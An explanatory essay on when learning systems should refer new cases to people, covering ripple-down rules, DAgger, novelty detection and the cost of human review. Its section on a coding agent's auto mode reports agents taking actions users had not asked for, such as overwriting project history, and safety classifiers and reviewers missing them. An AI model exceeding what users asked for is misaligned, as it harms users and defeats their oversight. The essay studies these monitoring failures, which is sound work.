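# How much human oversight learning systems need when they meet new problems

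## What a new problem is, and three ways a system can handle it

Some computer systems go on learning after people have put them to work. A program that sorts insurance claims may save each settled claim and consult it when a similar one arrives. An agent (here, a language model that plans and acts through software tools) may keep notes on how it got a task done. This works well while new problems resemble old ones. Eventually, though, such a system meets a problem that nothing it has saved will solve, and its designers must decide in advance what it will do. It can pass every such problem to a person, ask only when it finds nothing that fits, or work out an answer alone and save it for next time. The choice affects how often the system is wrong, as well as human oversight, meaning people's ability to see what the system does and correct it.

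The discussion below uses an invented example, a screening desk where a learning system checks export declarations and either releases or holds each shipment. Its figures are also invented and serve only to make the arithmetic concrete.

### What counts as a new case

A new case is a problem that none of the system's existing solutions would handle correctly, whether or not the system detects this.

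Under this definition, whether a problem is new depends on the system. Liu, Robertson and colleagues take the same view in *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents*, where an object may be new to one agent and familiar to another that knows more of the world. The definition also separates being new from looking new. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020) formalize this distinction in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*. They count a state of the world as novel if it differs from every state the agent has met before by more than a set limit, using a measure of dissimilarity suited to the task. In general, only an oracle, an imagined observer with the full record and the true measure, can apply this test. The agent has only its own reaction to go on, and Boult and colleagues call novelty "ignored" when the agent does not register the difference. Sometimes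 the agent could not have registered it, as when two declarations read word for word the same but one of the shipments contains a redesigned device.

Their framework counts some changes as novel that do not produce new cases in the sense used here. In one experiment, an agent moved a simulated cart left and right to keep a pole upright. When they changed the gravity or the length of the pole, the agent did just as well as before over a wide range, although its internal model still held the old values. A sideways force on the cart did hurt its performance. Only the sideways force produces a new case, because the agent's existing solution still works under the other changes. Distribution shift, a change between the cases a system learned from and those it now meets, likewise may or may not bring new cases.

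Three other kinds of case are easy to confuse with new ones. The first is a rare case, which may already have a good stored solution. Liu, Robertson and colleagues give the example of a chief executive's salary, which is far from everyone else's in the company but still known. If the screening desk sees a racehorse only twice a year but already has a correct ruling on racehorses, consulting an expert adds nothing.

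An ambiguous request lacks information about which meaning was intended. If a declaration lists "pumps", which could mean shoes or machinery, the person to ask is the exporter. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the ambiguity of a question, which is the number of correct answers it has, from its ambiguity for a particular model, which is the number of those answers the model can produce. Its example is the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, which has one correct answer for the 1967 film and another for the 2016 film. A model that knows only the 2016 film can produce only one of them. If the user meant the 1967 film, the question was both ambiguous and a new case for that model. Asking which film they meant would resolve the ambiguity, but the model still couldn't answer.

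The last of the three is the familiar case with high stakes. Suppose the desk has a clear and correct ruling on a dangerous chemical. The next shipment of it presents no new problem, but a mistake could hurt people, so the desk may still want someone to approve the decision. That person is a reviewer, who approves or rejects what the system proposes. An expert answers the system's questions about a case. One person may do both jobs.

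A system's doubt about its answer is a poor guide to the different reasons it might need to hold back. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on when language models should decline to answer, separates three grounds for declining, which are whether the question has an answer, how confident the model is, and whether answering fits human values. It notes that measures of confidence capture the other two poorly. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates eight grounds for an agent not to act, including high stakes, ambiguous actions and missing tools. It tests agents on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, in which the agent should carry out one task and refuse or query the other. A pair counts only if the agent gets both tasks right, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and acting at random scores at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored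 59.5%. The score covers all eight grounds, so it doesn't directly measure how well agents spot new cases, but it suggests that designers should not assume an agent can tell when to act and when to hold back.

### The store and how a system uses it

A store is the set of saved cases, rules, notes or procedures that a system consults when it meets a problem. One item in it is an entry. The standard account of how a store works comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which systems solve problems by adapting solutions to earlier ones. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, divided the work into four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. (They use "new case" for any incoming problem, which is wider than the use here.)

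A bicycle mechanic with a notebook of past repairs goes through the same steps. A customer brings in a bicycle that clicks at every turn of the pedals. The mechanic finds a similar case in her notebook (retrieve) and tightens the crank, which worked that time (reuse). The bicycle still clicks on a test ride, so she checks the pedals, finds a dry bearing and greases it (revise). She writes in the notebook that a click with a tight crank may come from the pedal (retain).

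People can enter this cycle at several points. In Aamodt and Plaza's scheme, a proposed solution can be tested by a teacher, in the real world or in a simulation, and either the user or the system may repair a solution that fails. If the answer came from asking the user, the system builds an entirely new case from it. The outcome of a medical treatment may take months to appear, so Aamodt and Plaza allow the system to store the case in the meantime as long as it marks the case as untested.

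The systems they surveyed, built long before language models, already differed in how much they involved people. PROTOS asked its user to explain any feature of a problem that it did not recognise. CASEY, which diagnosed heart disease, taught itself instead. Whenever its stored cases failed to give a correct solution, it used a slower causal model of the heart and saved the result as a case for future use.

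Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli (2025), in *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents*, restate the cycle for language-model agents. An entry has four parts: the problem, the solution, the outcome, and background data such as when and where the entry arose. Faced with a problem *q*, the agent retrieves every entry whose stored problem *P* is similar enough, that is, every entry for which

sim(*q*, *P*) ≥ τ,

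where τ is a cut-off the designer sets. One way to compute the similarity is to turn both texts into lists of numbers, with the language model's help, and measure the angle between them. If no entry reaches τ, the agent has a reason to ask. This is one form of a threshold, the level of doubt or unfamiliarity above which a system asks. A second cut-off governs the last step: the agent keeps a new entry if its estimated usefulness, which depends among other things on how novel it is and how well it worked, is high enough.

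Both rules can run without a person, but both rely on proxies for what the designer wants to know. An entry can be very similar to the current problem and still give the wrong result. The system then makes a false fit, which means it mistakes a new case for a familiar one.

### Three designs and three questions

Under *full referral*, a person decides every new case. The system only applies what people have put in the store.

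Under *selective asking*, the system makes a help request, a question it puts to an expert, only when it judges that no stored solution fits. Wang, He and Lu (2026), in *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, built such an agent for the video game Minecraft. When a step takes too long, the agent counts a failure and tries to correct itself. After more than three failures in a row, it asks a human expert. Wang and colleagues report that this arrangement raised success rates by 32% on tasks of normal difficulty and by nearly 70% on the hardest. The limit of three is adjustable; with a lower limit the agent would interrupt the expert more often, and with no limit it would never ask. The method suits Minecraft because a stuck agent causes a visible delay and little harm. The screening desk could not count failures this way, because a wrongly released shipment causes no delay.

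Under *self-teaching*, the system works out its own answer and saves it. *Memento* (2025) describes a language-model agent that retrieves an earlier case, adapts it, receives a score for the result, and adds the situation, the action and the score to its memory. The agent learns only by changing this memory, not the underlying language model. Such an agent saves self-written entries, which it makes from its own experience without a person supplying or approving them. A program may still do some checking. In *SimSkill* (2026), an agent for traffic simulation, a separate "critic" agent judges whether a solution met the task. When nothing called the critic, unevaluated experience could still reach the memory-update stage.

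These designs differ on three questions that a designer can answer independently, so they do not fit on a single scale from more oversight to less.

| Design | Who notices that the case is new? | Who supplies the answer? | Who writes the entry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full referral | A person | An expert | A person |
| Selective asking | The system | An expert | A person, or nobody |
| Self-teaching | The system | The system | The system |

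The word "nobody" is there because of agents like the Minecraft one. An expert may have to give that agent the same advice again, because the advice goes into its instructions for the current task, and Wang and colleagues had deliberately removed the memory from the agent they started with.

Liu, Robertson and colleagues describe a design that fits no single row, a robot that greets hotel guests. When it sees a face it does not recognise, it asks the guest's name. If the guest says "David", the robot takes some pictures, files them under that name and learns to recognise him. The robot writes the entry, but the guest supplies the name, so the entry is not strictly self-written. Nobody on the hotel's staff has checked it, though, and if the robot misheard the name, it will greet David wrongly until someone complains.

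In another mixture, the teacher and the system each supply part of the answer. *Analogy and metareasoning* (Goel, Fitzgerald and Parashar, 2020) lists four ways for an agent to deal with novelty and treats them as complementary: trial and error, learning from a teacher, analogy with stored cases, and reasoning about its own reasoning. One of the robots it describes learns a task from a human demonstration, stores it as a case, and transfers it to a scene with different objects. If the robot's two best guesses about which objects correspond have scores that are too close, it asks the teacher for another hint.

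Noticing may also need to be split further, because a system can register a difficulty without raising it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models can often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, yet rarely ask a clarifying question when simply told to answer. Giving them retrieved documents made them less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous. These findings concern ambiguity and may not carry over to new cases. If they do, a system with a well-filled store could be less likely to ask than one with an empty store, largely regardless of whether the store covers the case.

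### Four measures, and the cost of asking about everything new

Comparing designs takes at least four numbers.

The error rate on new cases is the share of new cases that receive a wrong answer, counted before anyone corrects it. The overall error rate can hide a high error rate on new cases. The screening desk receives 10,000 cases a month, of which 500 are new. A system that got every familiar case right and every new case wrong would have an overall error rate of only 5%, but an error rate on new cases of 100%.

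The asking rate is the share of all cases on which the system makes a help request. If the desk's system asked about exactly the 500 new cases, its asking rate would be 5%. The same 5% could also come from 500 questions about racehorses, so the asking rate means little without the error rate beside it. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) reports the two together. Across four kinds of task, a learned rule for when to seek support matched the error rate of an agent that decided for itself, while seeking support substantially less often. (In one of the four the support came from a database program, so not every request in that comparison cost a person's time.)

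The other two measures relate more directly to oversight. One is the share of errors caught, meaning the fraction of wrong answers that a person notices and corrects. If 100 of the desk's 500 new cases received wrong answers and people caught 30 of them, the error rate on new cases would be 20%, the share caught would be 30%, and 70 wrong decisions would stand. The other is the share of entries in the store that a person has seen. Full referral keeps this share at 100%. Under self-teaching, it falls as the store grows, unless someone goes back and reads the entries. Having seen an entry is a weak guarantee, since a person can mistake a bad rule for a good one.

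Now for the cost. Suppose an expert at the desk needs 12 minutes to decide a case. Sending all the new ones to an expert takes

500 × 12 minutes = 6,000 minutes = 100 hours a month,

or a bit under two-thirds of a full-time post, at 160 working hours a month. Many organisations could afford that. The hours may not fall when the cases do, however. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a person who is available only intermittently and answers at most one question per period, with several agents waiting. In that setting the right moment for one agent to ask depends on what the others need. A desk with 100 expert hours in its budget can still have shipments standing in a queue.

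This calculation also holds only if someone can already tell which 500 cases are new. Otherwise, the expert would have to review all 10,000 to be sure of reaching the new ones, which at 12 minutes a case would take 2,000 hours, or twelve and a half full-time posts. Even if a person could spot a new case in one minute, checking all 10,000 would take about 167 hours, longer than deciding the new cases.

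## Sending every new case to a person

Pathology laboratories have decades of experience with full referral. When a laboratory sends blood results to a doctor, a pathologist may add a comment on what they mean for the patient. In the 1980s the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney used an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, to write such comments. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, recounts how the difficulty of keeping its rules up to date led to a method called ripple-down rules. An expert writes every rule, one at a time, while the system is in daily use, and adds one only when a real case shows that a rule is missing or wrong.

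Paul Compton and R. Jansen, who devised the method, argued that experts never really explain how they reach a conclusion, but instead justify it in a way that depends on the case. So the expert doesn't have to give a general rule, only say what makes the new case different from one the system already handles.

### How an expert adds a rule

A correction takes five steps.

1. The system shows its conclusion for a case, and the expert sees that it is wrong.
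2. The expert gives the right conclusion.
3. The program brings up the "cornerstone case" of the rule that misfired, which is the stored case that led someone to write that rule.
4. The expert names a feature that separates the new case from the cornerstone case.
5. The program attaches a new rule to the old one as an exception, and saves the new case as the new rule's cornerstone.

Nobody edits or deletes the old rule. It still decides every case that the exception does not cover.

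Richards illustrates this with animals. Suppose an expert has shown the system a frog and then a leopard, and has written rules 1 and 2 for them. Then a toad arrives, which croaks like the frog and has black spots like the leopard. Rule 1 applies, so the system concludes "frog" and never reaches rule 2. This is a false fit, because the toad is a new case. The expert corrects the answer to "toad" and compares the toad with the stored frog. The expert then picks a feature that distinguishes them, say the toad's short back legs, and that feature becomes rule 3.

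| Rule | When the system tests it | Condition | Conclusion | Cornerstone case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | It croaks | Frog | A croaking frog |
| 2 | If rule 1 does not apply | It has black spots | Leopard | A growling, spotted leopard |
| 3 | If rule 1 applies | It has short back legs | Toad | A croaking, spotted toad |

Compton, Preston and colleagues explain in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* that the comparison in step 4 blocks any rule that would change the conclusion for a stored case, but that this is only a partial check. The expert could have picked the black spots instead, and the program would have accepted the rule because the stored frog has none. It would then have classified the next spotted frog as a toad. A correction can therefore cause a new false fit, and someone has to be watching when that happens.

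When the system reaches no conclusion, its rules are too narrow, and the expert adds an alternative rule instead of an exception at the point where the existing rules end. *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (2024) describes both repairs and applies the method to agents in a rescue exercise. In its example, a fire brigade agent is buried, and the default rule gives it no goal. The trainer marks this as wrong and sets the goal to "unbury". The program then writes an exception for buried agents and saves the agent's state at that moment as the cornerstone case.

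A later version of the method allows several conclusions for one case, so an animal can be classified as both a frog and an amphibian. The expert must then distinguish the new case from every stored case to which the new rule would wrongly apply. Compton and colleagues report that experts usually needed to look at only two or three stored cases to make a rule precise enough.

### What the rules cost, and what the reading costs

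*Paul Compton's home page* lists PEIRS, a pathology program with 2,000 rules, as the first of these systems in clinical use. Larger ones followed. *Ripple Down Rules*, a set of slides on the method, gives totals for seven stores at a large private pathology practice with laboratories in Australia and Asia. The stores had interpreted 6,302,456 cases. Pathologists had added 16,558 rules in 353 hours, which is about one rule for every 380 cases and 77 seconds per rule. Richards gives a similar figure of about a minute, and notes that the time did not rise as a store grew, even to thousands of rules. The two figures are not independent, because both come from Compton's work with Pacific Knowledge Systems, which sells the software and logged its use.

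Writing a rule for each of the invented screening desk's 500 new cases a month would take 10.7 hours, if customs specialists write rules as fast as pathologists (77 seconds each). Deciding those cases already takes 100 hours, so recording the answers as rules would add only about a tenth to the work.

However, the need for new rules may never end. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011), by Compton and three co-authors, used the company's logs to study stores as they aged, and found that experts were still adding rules years later. To explain this, the paper assumes that changes were continually needed and that the software made them easy. Designers therefore may not be able to treat full referral as a training period with an end date.

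The 353 hours also leave out the time needed to find the errors, which is larger. Compton and colleagues describe a well-known (and possibly apocryphal) program that deduced from laboratory results that a male patient was pregnant. Nobody had told it that only females become pregnant, and it could not detect that the case was beyond its knowledge, so this conclusion looked no different from its correct ones. They write that someone normally has to check all the output of such a system. If pathologists had spent ten seconds on each of the 6.3 million cases, the reading would have taken about 17,500 hours, roughly fifty times as long as writing the rules.

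In practice, laboratories eventually release some reports without having a person read them. According to the manual for Pacific Knowledge Systems' commercial software, *RippleDown Knowledge Builder Ver 8.1* (2019), an expert reviews the first report of each kind before it goes out and may then automate the release of later ones. *Auto-Validation with RippleDown* (Compton, 2013) describes how the pathologist looks at how often a comment has gone out unchanged and sets a percentage of such reports for automatic release. The program randomly selects the rest for a person to read. Across 7.5 million reports from 12 laboratories between April and September 2011, 85.4% went out without anyone checking them. The other 14.6% still came to about 1.1 million reports, or around 500 per laboratory per day.

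The 85.4%, which comes from a paper the vendor published, measures how many reports people skipped, not how many of those were right. The arrangement can also miss new cases. If a patient has something new that no rule tests for, the system will produce a familiar type of report. If the pathologist has set that type to 90% automatic release, there is a one in ten chance that anyone reads it.

The percentage also depends on which expert sets it. Compton cites two evaluations of Valab, another program for releasing laboratory results, in which specialists read the same reports and marked those that could go out without human review. Individual specialists marked from 75% to 95% of the reports, so the strictest would have held back five times as many as the most lenient.

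### When one decision leads to the next case

A mistake in one laboratory report does not affect the next, but an agent's wrong move puts it in a situation it would not otherwise have met. Richards describes a version of ripple-down rules for a flight simulator, with four sets of rules running at once for the elevator, flaps, roll and throttle. Much of a pilot's skill is hard to put into words, but an operator could look at a particular moment in a flight and correct what the program had done.

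DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", applies the same idea to sequences of actions in general. Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published it in 2011 to fix a weakness in ordinary imitation learning, where a program trains on recordings of an expert performing a task. The recordings include only the situations the expert gets into. Recordings of a good driver, for example, don't show the car half off the road, so a program trained on them doesn't learn how to get back.

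Suppose that the program picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step, as long as it stays in situations like the expert's. The task has *T* steps. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the program into unfamiliar territory, where it gets every later step wrong too. A first mistake at step 1 then costs *T* wrong steps, one at step 2 costs *T* − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is at most

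ε × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = ε × *T*(*T* + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of *T*. With an error probability of 1%, a 20-step task has up to 2.1 wrong steps on average. A 40-step task has up to 8.2, almost four times as many.

In DAgger, the program first trains on the expert's recording. It then attempts the task itself, and the expert labels every situation it reached with the action the expert would have taken. The program adds these labels to all the earlier data, trains again and makes another attempt. After enough rounds, it has learned from the situations that its own mistakes lead to. The error probability ε now applies to those situations as well, so one mistake no longer makes every later step wrong. The expected number of wrong steps is about ε × *T*, so it only doubles when the task doubles in length, from 0.2 for the 20-step task to 0.4 for the 40-step one.

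This counts disagreements with the expert. To bound the damage to the task, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell multiply that count by the most damage a single wrong action can do if the expert takes over straight afterwards. This factor is small when an expert can recover quickly, so the total still grows in proportion to *T*. But if nobody can undo the mistake, the factor can grow with *T* too, and the advantage over ordinary imitation may disappear.

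This improvement takes more work from the expert, who must label 2,000 situations for a hundred attempts at a 20-step task, including those where the program was already right. The program also has to make mistakes before the expert can show it how to recover. Mistakes do no harm in a racing game, one of the tests in the 2011 paper. The screening desk could not wrongly release a few shipments to see what happens next, but it could record the system's decisions without acting on them while an expert made the real ones.

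### Whether the person catches the error

Both methods assume that an expert will recognize a wrong answer when they see one. The published figures for ripple-down rules can't show whether this is true, because if a pathologist accepted a wrong comment, nobody wrote a rule and the error wasn't counted.

The assumption is doubtful when a person has to approve one proposal after another. Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests for approval pile up. Some of the most direct evidence on it comes from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In manual mode, the agent asks the user's permission before it runs a command that could change something. In "auto mode", a language model acting as a classifier decides whether to allow the command.

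Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a test with 1,053 paid professional testers recruited by a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permissions. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also ran the classifier on the same commands.

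People blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 and both allowed 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
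| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the classifier could have stopped a command, together they would have blocked 943 out of more than a thousand. That is six more than the classifier alone, and 110 would still have got past both.

The share of testers who blocked the dangerous command also fell over a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so it compares different people at different points, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. Even early on, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command, so fatigue cannot be the whole explanation, and shorter sessions would not have solved the problem.

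The 13.6% rate may not apply to human review in general. Anthropic sells the product, commissioned the study and published the results. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a deleted folder than a developer at work. They may also have assumed that a study would not let them do real harm. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual.

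Anthropic also looked at real sessions, though only ones that its safety monitoring had already flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but it is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and a language model graded the harm.

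An earlier engineering post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives a less favourable account of the classifier. It reports a test on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier let through 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the misses examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. An employee had refused each of the 52 actions or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample necessarily includes some that people caught. The post concedes that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully. The August article still recommends that users review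 high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

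### Approving a step and judging a plan

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless and right to approve, so that figure alone does not show carelessness. The August article reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task, which makes them thirteen times as likely to reject a plan as a single command.

Some of this difference may have nothing to do with attention. Users have more reasons to reject a plan, since a safe plan may still not be what they had in mind. Plans are also easier to judge, because they come before the work starts, are written in ordinary language, and concern a goal that the user knows better than the agent does. A permission prompt interrupts the work, and the user has to decide on one line of code whose effect may depend on things not on the screen. At the screening desk, a reviewer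 could probably judge a proposed rule for a whole class of goods better than the four-hundredth request to release a single box.

Users also turn off requests for approval. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts already off. An organisation that requires approval for everything may therefore get less review than one that rarely asks for it.

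Interrupting people less often does not by itself make them good at finding errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people supervise an agent that uses a web browser, in three studies with twelve participants each. In the first study, participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and read a record of every step. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In a simpler task, one participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held only two.

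The last study used a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. These are small studies of general users, and experts checking work in their own field might do better. Still, participants in the later studies had been told to look for errors, so routine clicking is not a good explanation for what they missed.

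### Where full referral is the right design

The evidence is strongest against asking a person to approve answers that the system has already produced. Every new case can instead go to an expert without a proposed answer, so that the expert decides it from the beginning.

Suppose the desk's system proposes a decision on each of its 500 new cases and gets 100 wrong. If a reviewer clicks through the proposals and catches errors at the rate of Anthropic's testers, about 14 get corrected and 86 remain. At the testers' rate after 50 prompts, 95 remain. The true rates at a customs desk could be different. But if an expert reads each declaration and writes the ruling without using the system's proposal, the only errors are the expert's own. The allowance of 12 minutes a case gives the expert time to do this. In the same 100 hours, a reviewer could click through 36,000 proposals at ten seconds each.

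Ripple-down rules partly ensure that a pathologist thinks about each case. Correcting the system requires the pathologist to supply an answer and say what sets the case apart, which is hard to do without thinking, but accepting its conclusion requires no action. A laboratory could measure the share of errors its experts catch, which can't be seen in normal operation, by borrowing Anthropic's technique and slipping a few reports with known errors into those they review before release.

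Full referral suits work where new cases are few enough for an expert to solve each one, and where avoiding mistakes matters more than saving the expert's time. The desk's 500 cases come to about 25 per working day, or five hours of work, which one person can do properly. Full referral also keeps the expert in practice. But if the desk cannot pick out the new cases and sends everything, the expert will spend most of the day on familiar cases with nothing wrong in them, like a programmer approving one harmless command after another.

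## Recognising that no stored solution fits

An expert at the screening desk has time to decide 500 new cases a month, but something must first separate them from the 9,500 familiar ones. To do this itself, a system needs a signal, a number it can compute for each case that tends to be higher or lower when no stored solution would give the right answer. Designers can choose from several signals, but each misses some new cases.

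### Comparing the case with the store

The simplest signal is the distance to the nearest stored case. Liu, Robertson and colleagues define a version of it for a system that sorts inputs into classes. The system computes a novelty score against each of the *k* classes it knows, for instance the distance from the average member, and keeps the smallest:

novelty(*x*) = min(distance to class 1, …, distance to class *k*).

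If even the smallest score reaches the threshold, the input may belong to a class the system has never seen. Because the system uses the smallest score, it does not ask about a merely rare case such as the racehorse, which is close to the stored case.

Distance fails when a small change in the input changes the answer. Suppose the desk has a ruling on "lithium batteries for laptop computers". One exporter declares the same goods as "notebook power packs, Li-ion", and another declares "damaged lithium batteries for laptop computers", which need a different ruling. The second text is probably closer to the stored one. If so, any threshold loose enough to match the reworded declaration will also match the damaged batteries, which is a false fit. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) makes this argument in general for programs that save a language model's answers and reuse them for similar questions.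 The paper is about attackers who plant bad entries, but the argument also holds without an attacker. It also reports that such pairs are common in practice, because the similarity scores of correct and incorrect matches overlap.

A threshold can also stop working when someone updates the software. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) compares two models that turn text into lists of numbers. Under the first, a question and its nearest neighbour typically had a similarity of 0.55. Under the second, random pairs of questions averaged higher than that, so a threshold of 0.55 would have matched almost everything. The equivalent threshold for the second model was 0.85. If the desk switched from the first model to the second and kept its threshold at 0.55, the system would almost stop asking, without any visible error.

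A rule-based system can instead record, for each rule, the range of values that every feature took in the cases the rule handled correctly, and request help when a new case falls outside those ranges. This could have caught the error when the program diagnosed a pregnancy in a man. If the rule had only ever applied to women, "male" would not have been among its recorded values, and the program could have requested help without any information about biology.

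This signal misses new combinations of familiar values. A rule may have released 400-kilogram shipments of a solvent to one country and one-kilogram samples to another. A 400-kilogram shipment to the second country is then within the known range for both weight and destination, even if nobody has ever decided on such a shipment.

It also raises many false alarms while a rule is young. Suppose a rule has handled *n* cases, and another familiar case arrives from the same source. Its weight is equally likely to hold any rank among the *n* + 1 weights, so the chance that it is the lightest or the heaviest so far is

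2/(*n* + 1).

The chance that a new case falls outside the range already seen for a single feature is 20% after nine cases and 2% after 99. But if the rule tracks ten unrelated features, the chance that at least one is out of range after 99 cases is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Some of the extra questions to people are still useful, since people have tested newer rules least.

### Confidence and disagreement

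Many systems attach a probability to each possible answer, and a designer can have the system prompt a person for help when the highest probability is low. Other versions use the gap between the two most likely answers, or the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread across the answers.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these measures address the wrong problem. A network trained to tell cats from dogs has to divide its probability between those two answers. Shown an airplane, it may confidently choose one of them if the picture happens to contain a feature that separates cats from dogs. A familiar but ambiguous picture, however, can leave it undecided. Low confidence means that the network cannot decide between the answers it knows, not that none of them applies.

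Li and colleagues also conclude that none of the common remedies they examine, including larger models, more data and an extra "unseen" class during training, removes the problem. They accept that a model's confidence sometimes does reasonably well on standard tests. A designer can therefore use it, but should expect some confident errors that no threshold will catch.

Another option is to put the case to several models and ask an expert when they disagree. This would work well if models made their mistakes independently. Three models that were each wrong 20% of the time would then all be wrong on only 0.8% of cases. In practice, their mistakes overlap heavily. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. Choosing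 more accurate models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that their errors are more strongly correlated.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. A majority vote scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

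These figures are stronger evidence against voting than against asking an expert. The vote was wrong on 15.7% of the questions, but every model was wrong on only 1.6%, so in about nine in ten of the vote's errors at least one model had the right answer. A system that asked an expert whenever any model disagreed would have caught those errors. It would also have asked about many questions that the vote got right, because with 15 models of uneven quality, at least one nearly always disagrees. On a truly new case, every model may be wrong.

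### Separate detectors and self-questioning

A designer can also train a second program to learn only what familiar inputs look like and give anything else a high score. The unfamiliar inputs it misses depend on what it examines. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by measuring distances between the network's internal features. Given one dog and one familiar picture, this detector would give the dog the higher score only about 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The network had never needed to learn what separates a dog from a cat, so its internal features for the two were similar.

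Even when the features contain the difference, the detector may not identify which ones matter. In a larger experiment, restricting a detector to the most useful features raised its score by more than ten percentage points on average. But finding those features required examples of the new inputs, and features chosen to catch one kind of new input made the detector worse at catching others. A desk that tuned its detector on last year's new chemicals might make it worse at catching this year's new shipping routes.

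Language models can provide a further signal by examining a proposed answer in words. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) describes a robot planner in which the model first lists possible actions. It then retrieves worked examples of reasoning about similar instructions and explains which actions fit the current one. The planner uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to set a cut-off score, and discards the options that fall below it. If more than one option remains, it asks the user to clarify. For example, a robot told to bring "that soda" should do so if the only soda on the counter is a can of Coke, but should ask which one the user means if there is also a Sprite.

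Self-questioning is limited because the model checks its answer with the same knowledge that produced it. A model that has no information about an export restriction can repeatedly review its decision to release a shipment without finding the mistake.

### What the threshold does to the desk's workload

Suppose the desk installs a detector that flags 90% of new cases and 4% of familiar ones, and that every flag becomes a help request. In a month it produces

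500 × 0.90 + 9,500 × 0.04 = 450 + 380 = 830 help requests.

Answering the month's 830 requests at 12 minutes each takes an expert 166 hours, a little over one full-time post. The detector wrongly matches the other 50 new cases to stored solutions, so the expert is never asked about them. It wrongly flags only 4% of familiar cases, but there are so many of these that they make up 46% of the requests. If only 50 cases a month were new, the same detector would make 443 requests, of which only 45 would concern a new case.

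Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The high and low settings below are invented too.

| Threshold | New cases flagged | Familiar cases flagged | Help requests | Expert hours | New cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 1% | 445 | 89 | 150 |
| Middle | 90% | 4% | 830 | 166 | 50 |
| Low | 98% | 15% | 1,915 | 383 | 10 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds about four requests for each additional new case caught. Lowering it from middle to low adds 27 per additional case, which take more than five hours of an expert's time. Whether that time is justified depends on the harm a wrong release can do. Only a better signal would reduce the numbers in both columns at once.

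The choice of measure can hide the missed cases. Liang and colleagues define an overask rate, the share of clear tasks on which the planner is uncertain, and an overstep rate, the share of its confident decisions that are wrong. For the desk at the middle setting, the overask rate would be 4% and, assuming the system gets its familiar cases right, the overstep rate would be 50 out of 9,170, or about 0.5%. Both rates look reassuringly low, even though the system answers one new case in ten wrongly.

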